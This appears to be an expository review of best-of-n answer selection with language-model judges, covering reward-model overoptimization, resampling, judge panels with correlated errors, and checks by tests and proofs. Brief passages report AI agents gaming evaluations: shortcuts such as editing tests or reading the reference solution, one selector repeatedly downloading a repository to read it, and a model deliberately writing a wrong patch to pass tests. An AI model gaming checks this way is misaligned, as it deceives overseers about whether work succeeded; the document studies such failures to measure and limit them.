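| Rise, then fall | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates |
| Fall, then rise | Wrong candidates | Correct candidates |
| Steady decline | Wrong candidates | Wrong candidates, or equal |

If scores have no upper limit, success eventually approaches 100% in the first and third rows and 0% in the other two. With a capped scale, success approaches the accuracy of the candidates that get the top score.

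For the rise and fall, Yano and colleagues estimate the pool size at which the best wrong candidate catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

Suppose the judge's scores for correct candidates average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for wrong candidates average 0. If the wrong candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A small change in the spread of the wrong candidates' scores can therefore determine whether a designer ever sees the decline.

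Yano and colleagues checked the pattern by scoring the stored samples from *Large Language Monkeys* with six reward models. The samples contain 10,000 candidates for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct candidates had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong candidates often varied more, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. In some settings accuracy did fall as the pool grew, and in others it levelled off or kept improving slowly.

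They also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. As candidates arrive, the system fits two bell curves to their scores and assumes the curve with the higher average represents the correct candidates. If the other curve is wider and the pool has passed the estimated n*, the system stops generating. With a reward model that was especially prone to the decline, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where the decline occurred and saved computation. It did not raise accuracy on other problems.

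The rule never stops before 32 candidates, because the estimates are unreliable in smaller pools, so it stops too late if the best pool size is seven. It also mislabels the two groups if the judge gives wrong answers higher scores on average, which is when a designer most needs a warning.

### Evidence that larger pools keep helping

Many systems never reach the point where more candidates make the answer worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n selection on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, chose from pools of 4, 8, 20 and 40 candidates, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answers. These beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with forty. The average quality of the whole pool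 stayed about the same, so the improvement came from selection.

This is good evidence against the idea that more candidates usually make the answer worse. It is weaker evidence about true quality, since the grader is also a language model, from the same family as one of the judges. If judge and grader share a false belief, an answer that exploits it counts as an improvement. The judges in this paper also normally score answers against a checklist written for each question, and few ordinary prompts have one. Forty candidates may also be too few to show a decline, since the decline Cobbe and colleagues found began after 400.

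*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) checked whether selection favors shortcuts that pass the final tests without solving the task, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. Its system generates several possible actions at each step of an agent's work, and a model selects one. Selection raised pass rates, but a judge found shortcuts in only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, and no setting had significantly more than its baseline. In one of these attempts, the selector kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. The check covers only deliberate-looking shortcuts, so it would not detect an honest but wrong solution that the judge overrates.

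These results are compatible with the theory. If a judge's high scores are reliable, every increase in n can improve the selected answer. Adding candidates can help even when those scores are unreliable, but only up to a turning point. Without true scores, a designer cannot tell from the judge's ratings when that point has passed, because the winner's score rises either way.

### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

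Capping n avoids the decline but gives up any benefit of a larger pool. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to keep the large pool while trusting the judge's score less for unusual candidates. They reason that a reward model is accurate on text that resembles its training data, and that a large pool contains more text that doesn't.

To measure how unusual a candidate is, they train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce part of the reward model's internal activity when it reads ordinary answers from the generator. The predictor does this well for familiar text and badly for unfamiliar text. Its error becomes a penalty:

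adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

The system returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adds about as much computation as scoring each candidate again. It requires access to the reward model's internal activity, so it doesn't work with a judge available only as an online service.

Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and pools of up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, not on the other two tasks in the table, which are harder mathematics and a mixed set of difficult reasoning problems.

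| Task | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At 512 candidates the penalty helped on every task. A fairer comparison is with the reward model at its best pool size, since a designer could generate fewer candidates. By that standard, the combination gained 1.8 points on GSM8K but scored lower on the other two tasks. However, the best pool size is known only in hindsight, and the penalty makes a bad choice of n much less harmful.

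On the two harder tasks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's score. Using the penalty alone meant returning the most ordinary-looking candidate. The reward model was so unreliable on these tasks that its scores made the choice worse.

Part of the penalty's benefit may come from catching formatting errors. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The solution also lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A simple format check might also have rejected it.

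A larger predictor did not help, because it reproduced the reward model's activity more accurately even on unusual text, which made unusual candidates harder to detect. The penalty also has a more basic limit, since a familiar answer can still be wrong. In the thought experiment, the generator writes the favored wrong answer on a tenth of its tries, so the predictor would see that answer often in training, and it would receive little or no penalty.

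### Returning the most frequent winner

The result of top-score selection also depends heavily on which candidates happen to be in the pool, a weakness that *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. On one mathematics question, a random candidate was right 30% of the time. Top-score selection did better, but it was right less than 80% of the time even with very large pools. For about 175 of 500 questions, selection from 64 candidates was right between 10% and 90% of the time. On many of these questions, repeating the whole process many times would still select the correct answer more often than any other.

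Their method imitates that repetition without generating more text. From a pool of N candidates, the system draws a random subset of m, allowing repeats, and records the final answer of the top-scoring candidate in it. It does this thousands of times and returns the answer recorded most often. Cobbe and colleagues had tried a simpler method, in which only the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer.

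The subsets have to be smaller than the pool. If the subset size m equalled the pool size N, the pool's top-scoring candidate would appear in about 63% of the subsets and win each of them, so the method would return the same answer as ordinary top-score selection. Rakhsha and colleagues set m to the square root of N or choose it automatically, and the two versions perform about equally well.

The paper's method beat top-score selection in 25 of the 30 combinations of task, generator and reward model tested. The table shows results for one generator (Qwen2.5-3B) and one reward model (GRM), with 128 candidates and an automatically chosen m.

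| Task | Top score | Answer vote | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

The method's largest gain on MATH-500 was 11.4 points, with Llama-3.1-8B and another reward model. A plain answer vote alone gained 9.1 of those points, so the fair comparison is with the better of the two simple rules. In the table, the method beats the better rule by 1.9 to 4 points on four tasks and does slightly worse on the fifth.

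The gains from resampling can't be compared directly with those from the unfamiliarity penalty, because the two papers use different generators, reward models and pool sizes. Resampling needs only the scores and final answers, so it works with any judge that returns scores, but the answers must be short, as in an answer vote. The penalty can also be used on essays and programs, although Yu and colleagues tested it only on questions with checkable answers.

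Resampling protects against a wrong answer that the judge scores highly but the generator rarely produces, since most small subsets won't contain it. In the thought experiment with 16 candidates, subsets of four and assorted wrong answers that all differ, resampling returns the correct answer about 71% of the time, compared with 19% for top-score selection. With 100 candidates and subsets of ten, the highly scored wrong answer wins most of the subsets in most pools, and success falls to about 12%. Resampling delays the decline, but success will eventually fall if the subsets keep growing with the pool.

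## What a panel of judges adds

Penalizing unfamiliar candidates and resampling the pool both still rely on one judge. A panel has several judges assess each candidate and combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote. This helps when one judge accepts a wrong answer but most of the panel rejects it, so a panel's value depends on whether its judges make different mistakes.

### The case for a panel

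The mathematical argument goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is right, and each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such results as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to make correct decisions.

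For the theorem to apply to judges, each judge must accept correct candidates more than half the time and wrong candidates less than half the time. In the earlier example, the generator is right 30% of the time, and each judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If three such judges err independently, the majority's acceptance rate is given by the formula for a majority of three redundant circuits, 3R² − 2R³, where R is one judge's acceptance rate. The majority accepts 97.2% of correct candidates and 10.4% of wrong ones.

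By the success formula, the precision ceiling rises from 66% with one judge to 80% with three. Five independent judges would raise it to 88%, and nine to 96%.

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority decides as any one of them would, and the ceiling stays at 66%. Real panels fall between this case and full independence. Suppose 10% of wrong candidates fool every judge, and the judges err independently on everything else, with each judge's overall rates unchanged. A majority of three then has a ceiling of 76%, and no number of judges can raise it above 81%.

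Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, turn the independent case into a guarantee. It covers tasks with a fixed input and a clear right answer, such as finding a particular word in a text. If each of K independent judges accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and f is below one half, the majority accepts it with probability at most

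exp(−2K(½ − f)²).

With f = 0.2 and 25 judges, this limit is 1.1%. The judges can be repeated calls to one model. Rautenberg and Schippkus assume that calls are independent if each starts in a fresh context, with no record of the others. A fresh context stops one call from influencing the next, but all the calls use the same model and so share any false information it has learned.

The experiment could not detect that problem because its judges were built to satisfy the formula's assumptions. The answers came from a real model, Qwen3-4B, but a program simulated the judges by taking the true verdict on each answer and flipping it with probability 0.25, independently each time. The results therefore matched the formula.

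The best-known early evidence from real judges comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). *Replacing Judges with Juries* compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

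| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at less than a seventh of the cost. But its lead over its best member was small, and Haiku alone did better on HotpotQA. Much of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. These models are now old, and the judges could see the correct answer.

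### How many independent judges a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the independence of judges from different companies. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. The correct label for each item was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

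On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of judges. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging divides the variance only by

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

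For Kohli's panel, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

Hard items could produce some of this correlation, because even unrelated judges tend to fail on the same ambiguous sentences. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. Items may still be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't show.

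Shared errors make even a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same ability would be wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent this. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy by almost three points.

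Other panels have produced similar figures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation among them was 0.206, which makes the ten worth 3.51 independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three datasets as Kohli and found an effective number of only about two.

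Adding a different type of model to a panel may not make the errors independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. They checked how three ordinary language-model judges rated the items on which one such model, Jev, was most confidently wrong. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. No jury that took the median of the judges' ratings was significantly more accurate than its best member.

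The effective number measures how much independent information a panel has, but a panel with little of it can still be accurate. Hossain and colleagues show this with three groups of judges on two sets of paired responses: RewardBench, which covers several skills, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety.

| Judges | RewardBench: effective number | RewardBench: average judge | RewardBench: majority | PKU-SafeRLHF: effective number | PKU-SafeRLHF: average judge | PKU-SafeRLHF: majority |
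|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% | 2.32 | 65% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.37 | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% | 3.11 | 67% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three frontier models formed the most accurate panel even though their errors were the most alike. Adding weaker judges brought more independent information but also more mistakes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models were not much better than the others, the mixed panel did best. The majority vote of the three frontier models was less accurate there than the average of their individual accuracies.

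Li and colleagues found that choosing panel members for their differences can help a little. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with models that ranked 15th or lower but made different mistakes. The accuracy of the majority vote rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Finding the right replacements required items with known answers.

### The panel or its best member

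A panel can do worse than one good judge when errors are correlated, because several weaker judges that share a mistake can outvote it. Kohli compared the nine-judge panel with its best member on the three datasets and on RewardBench. The last column shows the majority's simulated accuracy if the same judges had erred independently.

| Test | Best judge | Panel of nine | Panel, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
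| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on the other three tests.

A panel offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, since nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. Kohli identified the best judge from the correct labels and acknowledges that these would not normally be available. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

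Kohli suggests that the earlier, more favorable results came from comparing a panel with the average judge. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the panel that Verga and colleagues tested beat each of its members on two of the three question sets. But it led by at most 0.014 in kappa on those sets, so neither study gives much reason to expect a panel to be far better than a well-chosen judge.

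A designer who can label some examples can test the judges before choosing one. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 labelled items will usually be within 5 or 6 percentage points of its true accuracy. That is enough to rule out a judge that is 15 points worse than another, but not to separate two that are almost equally good, where the choice matters less. Without labelled examples, a panel is the safer option, though nine judges cost far more to run than one.

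### When extra votes lower the precision ceiling

Best-of-n selection depends on the two acceptance rates, so accuracy on labelled items doesn't directly show how a panel affects it. Iyengar tested a panel's effect on selection with eight language-model judges and candidates from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each vote came from a judge picked at random from the eight, and the majority decided whether to accept a candidate.

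In the analysis, each candidate has its own probability of winning a vote. As the number of votes grows, the majority ends up accepting the candidates whose probability is above one half and rejecting the rest. Voting therefore removes mistakes that only a minority of judges make and reinforces mistakes that most of them make.

Two panels with the same average false acceptance rate per vote can therefore behave differently. Suppose again that the generator is right 30% of the time and that each vote accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If every wrong candidate has a 20% chance of being accepted in each vote, a large panel will reject nearly all of them. But if a quarter of the wrong candidates are accepted in 80% of votes and the others in none, a large panel will accept nearly all of that quarter. The false acceptance rate then rises from 20% for a single vote to about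 25% for the panel, and the precision ceiling falls from 66% to 63%, even though the panel accepts nearly every correct candidate.

Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates with one vote, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k votes. Extra votes lower the ceiling when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. In the example, the factors are 1.25 and 1.11.

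The real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA:

| Effect of nine votes instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| True acceptance rate | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Ceiling on individual questions | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling | stayed at 72% | rose from 57% to 64% |
| Success rate | changed by −0.3 to +0.1 points | rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64 |

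The panel did not help on MATH-500 because many wrong answers convinced most of the judges. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges. Nine votes also did little harm, because the two acceptance rates rose by nearly the same factor. On GPQA, fewer wrong answers had majority support, and the panel helped more as the pool grew because the precision ceiling limits large pools more than small ones.

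As with the coding agents, average error rates predicted the gain poorly. Iyengar's forecast using average rates for all the GPQA questions was at least twice the real gain. A forecast that kept each question's own candidates and verdicts was accurate to within 0.2 points.

Extra votes also use computation that could produce more candidates. If a judge call takes as much computation as writing a candidate, nine votes on each of 16 candidates use the same total as one vote on each of 80. Iyengar compared policies under a range of fixed budgets. On GPQA, always using nine votes fell an average of 3.8 points short of the best possible plan, while always using one vote fell 2.6 points short. On MATH-500, the gaps were 1.7 points with nine votes and 0.1 with one.

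Judges can also contribute scores instead of votes. Iyengar tested top-score selection with a pooled score from Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers. The score did well on MATH-500, where extra votes didn't help, and badly on GPQA, where they did. Weaver's result depends on the few candidates with the highest scores, so it differs from voting in how it chooses the winner as well as in how it combines judges. Weaver's failure on GPQA shows that pooling many judges doesn't make a score reliable enough for top-score selection on every kind of question.

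### Stricter voting rules

Instead of using a majority vote, a panel can require every judge to accept a candidate, or let a few judges veto it. These rules reduce false acceptances but also reject more correct candidates. The table shows success rates under accept-then-pick selection for three independent judges with the usual rates of 90% and 20%, and a generator that is right 30% of the time.

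| Candidates | One judge | Majority of three | All three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 | 58% | 67% | 62% |
| 16 | 66% | 80% | 96% |

Requiring all three judges to agree rejects 27% of correct candidates, compared with 3% under majority rule. If there is only one candidate, rejecting it leaves the user with no answer. A pool of sixteen usually contains another correct candidate that all three judges accept, so the low false acceptance rate of 0.8% matters much more than the rejections. Best-of-n selection can therefore use a stricter rule than a system that reviews one answer at a time. The size of the benefit in this example depends on the judges being independent.

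*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a veto with real judges. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written about 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

A majority vote didn't correct this tendency, accepting 81% of invalid feedback. Letting any four of the fourteen judges veto an item reduced that to 69%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number, so the veto doesn't remove the need for labelled examples.

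These rates would make little difference to selection. If 92.5% of a generator's feedback is valid, the success formula gives the veto panel a precision ceiling of 94.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone accepted 46.5% of the invalid feedback and 83.8% of the valid feedback, for a ceiling of 95.7%. One strict judge would have done slightly better than the veto panel, provided the pool was large enough to make up for the valid feedback the judge rejected.

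A veto also needs a rule for missing verdicts, since about 10% of the judges' outputs in this study were missing or unusable. If all 14 judges respond, requiring 11 approvals is the same as letting any four judges veto. When some don't, the approval rule counts each missing verdict as a rejection, while the veto rule ignores it. Jain and colleagues found the veto much more robust for this reason.

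Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, required unanimity from panels judging SQL database queries. They formed every possible panel of one to six judges from six open-weight models. They checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten test databases and comparing the results with those of a query written by a person.

Some individual judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three accepted somewhat fewer wrong queries and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, because each added judge can veto a query. Five of the six query-writing models were right on almost every prompt, so the false acceptance rates are based on few wrong queries. Results varied widely among panels of the same size.

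Voting rules more elaborate than a plain majority may not be worth using. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose the best voting rule for a new dataset using 100 labelled examples. The program chose a plain majority on all eight outside datasets, although its options included rules that discount agreement between judges with similar errors.

### Letting the judges discuss

In a vote, a judge that has noticed a real error counts for no more than one that has missed it. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets judges share what they find. Each judge first independently lists the faulty steps in a solution. Another model, the moderator, then calls on the judges in turn to defend or withdraw their claims, and writes up the conclusions. The moderator sees only the judges' lists and arguments, not the problem or the solution.

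The main test used 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had marked the wrong steps in these solutions. The score combines the share of wrong steps the judges flagged with the share of correct steps they did not flag, and a perfect score is 100.

| Panel | Best member alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open-weight models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
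| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |

Discussion greatly improved the open-weight panels but added almost nothing when one member, GPT-5.4, was much better than the others. On a second benchmark, the panel of three gpt-oss-120b copies scored only 5.8 points higher than the best single copy.

Three copies of one model flagged many more of the real errors together than any of them did alone. The copies should share their false beliefs, but a judge reading a long solution also overlooks flaws that it would notice on another reading. Combining several readings can correct these oversights even if it leaves the shared false beliefs in place, so the gain is compatible with the evidence on correlated errors.

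Most of the benefit came from pooling the judges' findings rather than from discussion. When Wang and colleagues flagged every step that any judge had flagged, they got most of the improvement, and two of the six panels did better than with discussion. A majority vote scored 9 to 26 points lower than discussion because the judges often flagged different steps, so most real errors didn't get enough votes.

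That result may not carry over to choosing whole candidates. The panel of smaller models flagged about 15% of the sound steps after discussion. If those false alarms were independent, a correct nine-step solution would have only about a one in four chance of having no steps flagged. False alarms may be less common in solutions that are correct throughout, but Wang and colleagues measured only how well the panels located faulty steps, not how often they would select a correct solution. A selector could instead compare how many serious faults the panel finds in each candidate, so no candidate would need to be free of them.

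Discussion requires many more calls, but cheap judges can offset the cost. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b made 2,173 calls to assess the 200 solutions, at a total cost of $12.35. Using one call to Claude Opus 4.6 per solution cost $79.13 and scored 73.7, below the panel's 82.3.

The panel's verdict also still depends on a single model, the moderator. Changing only the moderator moved the open-weight panels' scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points. In a simpler version, one model reads the solution and all the judges' lists, then writes the final verdict itself. The choice of that model moved the scores by more than 6 points. A designer who adds judges to avoid depending on one model therefore has to test the model that combines their findings.

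## Checks that do not rest on a judge's opinion

Adding judges to a panel helps less than expected because the judges often make the same mistakes. A selector can also use checks that don't rely on a model's opinion, such as running a candidate program, verifying a formal proof, or searching documents for a claim. These checks make mistakes too, but for different reasons. A judge may accept a wrong program because the explanation is convincing or the judge has misunderstood the task. A wrong program passes a test suite only if none of the tests exposes the fault, however convincing the explanation is.

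The difference matters when a candidate must pass both the judge and the tests. The usual judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct candidate and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, only 6% of wrong candidates pass both. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, adding the tests raises the precision ceiling from 66% to 87%. Real tests and judges are unlikely to be fully independent, since both can miss the same rare input.

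### What tests, proofs and sources establish

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows only that the code works on that input. One problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows a model's solution that also converts each number to an integer, so 2.5 comes back as 2. The original tests used only whole numbers, so the solution passed.

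A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. If it accepts a proof, the proof is correct. It may reject a correct proof, for example because checking takes too long, but generating more candidates can compensate for this. If a generator writes a correct proof 30% of the time and the checker accepts only a tenth of those, a hundred candidates still give a 95% chance that the checker accepts at least one.

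The checker does not establish that the formal statement means what the user intended. In the counting puzzle, a candidate could formalize the question as "how many ways can three digits from 0 to 9 add up to 5?" and prove that the answer is 21. The proof would be sound, but the user's question doesn't allow a leading zero. If a person writes and reviews the statement beforehand, all the candidates have to prove the same thing, and this risk doesn't grow with n. If each candidate supplies its own statement, a mistaken but provable one has more chances to win as n grows.

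A source check searches documents for text that supports a claim. It would help with the question about the capital of the 2022 World Cup host, because any reference work contradicts the claim that Dubai is the capital of Qatar. But it would not rule out the answer "Moscow, the capital of Russia, which hosted the World Cup in 2018", because an encyclopedia supports both claims even though neither answers the question. The source may also be wrong or out of date. Finding an exact quotation is mechanical, but deciding whether a passage supports a paraphrase usually takes a language model, which can reintroduce a judge's errors.

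### A program that passes its tests but not the judge

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which tests and judges disagreed about a patch to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The task was to make Astropy's reader for one type of data file treat capital and small letters alike. In these files, NO marks a missing value. The correct patch converts each entry to capitals before comparing it with "NO", while the wrong patch checks only for "NO" and "no".

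| Entry in the file | Correct patch | Wrong patch | Do the tests include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | missing value | missing value | yes |
| no | missing value | missing value | yes |
| No | missing value | not recognized | no |

The tests accept both patches, but model judges correctly rejected the wrong one because it doesn't handle "No". These judges could compare it with the correct patch, which a judge in best-of-n selection can't do. A model deliberately wrote the wrong patch to get past the tests, so the case shows that tests can accept a wrong patch, but not how often they do.

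Suppose a generator writes sixteen patches, eight right and eight wrong. The tests accept all sixteen, so a random pick is right half the time. The judge's objection identifies a specific entry, "No", which a developer can add to the tests so that they reject all eight wrong patches. A selector could therefore let a judge overrule the tests only when the judge supplies an input that makes the program fail. A specific input can also show that a judge was wrong to approve a program. In Gozel's experiment, Claude Opus approved an interval program that incorrectly returns 1–4 when run on 1–2 and 3–4.

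### When a model writes the tests

A test's errors have different causes from the generator's only if the test's author doesn't share the generator's misunderstanding. A model with the misconception in Gozel's experiment could write a test that expects 1–4, and every candidate with the same fault would pass it.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that letting a model run its own tests doesn't make it a reliable reviewer. Ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of which failed hidden tests from the projects' developers. The reviewers could write and run tests but were right only 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

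This sample was hard because every wrong piece in it was work that a coding agent had already submitted as finished. The agents had also relied on their own tests, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Best-of-n selection works with a similar sample whenever the generator tests its work before submitting it.

Model-written tests can also reject correct code. *QTestBench* (2026) measured this on programs for quantum computers. Qwen3-Coder's tests scored 0.37 for accepting correct code, so they would discard many good candidates. Gemini 3 Pro's tests scored 0.96 on the same measure but only 0.67 for detecting bugs.

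### Why later attempts bring in more wrong programs

Stroebl and colleagues studied systems that keep sampling until a program passes its tests. They checked programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, and used much larger test suites to determine which programs were correct. Imperfect tests impose a precision ceiling, as imperfect judges do, and the ceiling was lower for weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o, then a leading model.

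As the number of attempts rose across a set of tasks, wrong programs also made up a growing share of the programs that passed the tests. Each attempt is independent of the last, but the system finishes the easy tasks first, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where the generator is usually wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rates based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 100 tasks, these rates give the following results:

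| Attempt | Tasks without an accepted program | Share of those that are hard | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of newly accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 42% | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 33.1 | 83% | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 97% | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58% |
| 4 | 11.7 | over 99% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62% |

Unlimited attempts would raise the number of correct programs from 56 to 72 and the number of wrong ones from 11 to 28. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt slightly increases the net benefit and the third reduces it, so the system should stop after two. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one. If it does more than about five times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good.

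In their HumanEval tests, Stroebl and colleagues considered a case where a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best number of attempts in that case was five or fewer for all four models they compared. It was much higher for some other models and ratios of harm to benefit because the share of wrong programs rose more slowly, a difference they could not explain. They also do not estimate the ratio for any real use.

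The exact figures are out of date, since frontier models now score at least 95% on both sets of exercises, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming. But the mechanism still applies whenever some tasks are harder than others and the check can't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. If a program passes after ten others have failed, a designer has reason to trust it less than one that passed on the first try.

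### Better generators need better tests

A more accurate generator writes fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them may pass the tests. Iyengar measured this share, the false acceptance rate, for 17 models using HumanEval+, which adds more extensive tests to HumanEval. The original tests' rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and it correlated strongly with the models' accuracy.

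Iyengar found the same pattern on MBPP and CodeContests. The HumanEval and MBPP results come from reanalyzing samples Stroebl and colleagues released, so they are not independent evidence. For CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the tests. A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to involve cases the tests leave out.

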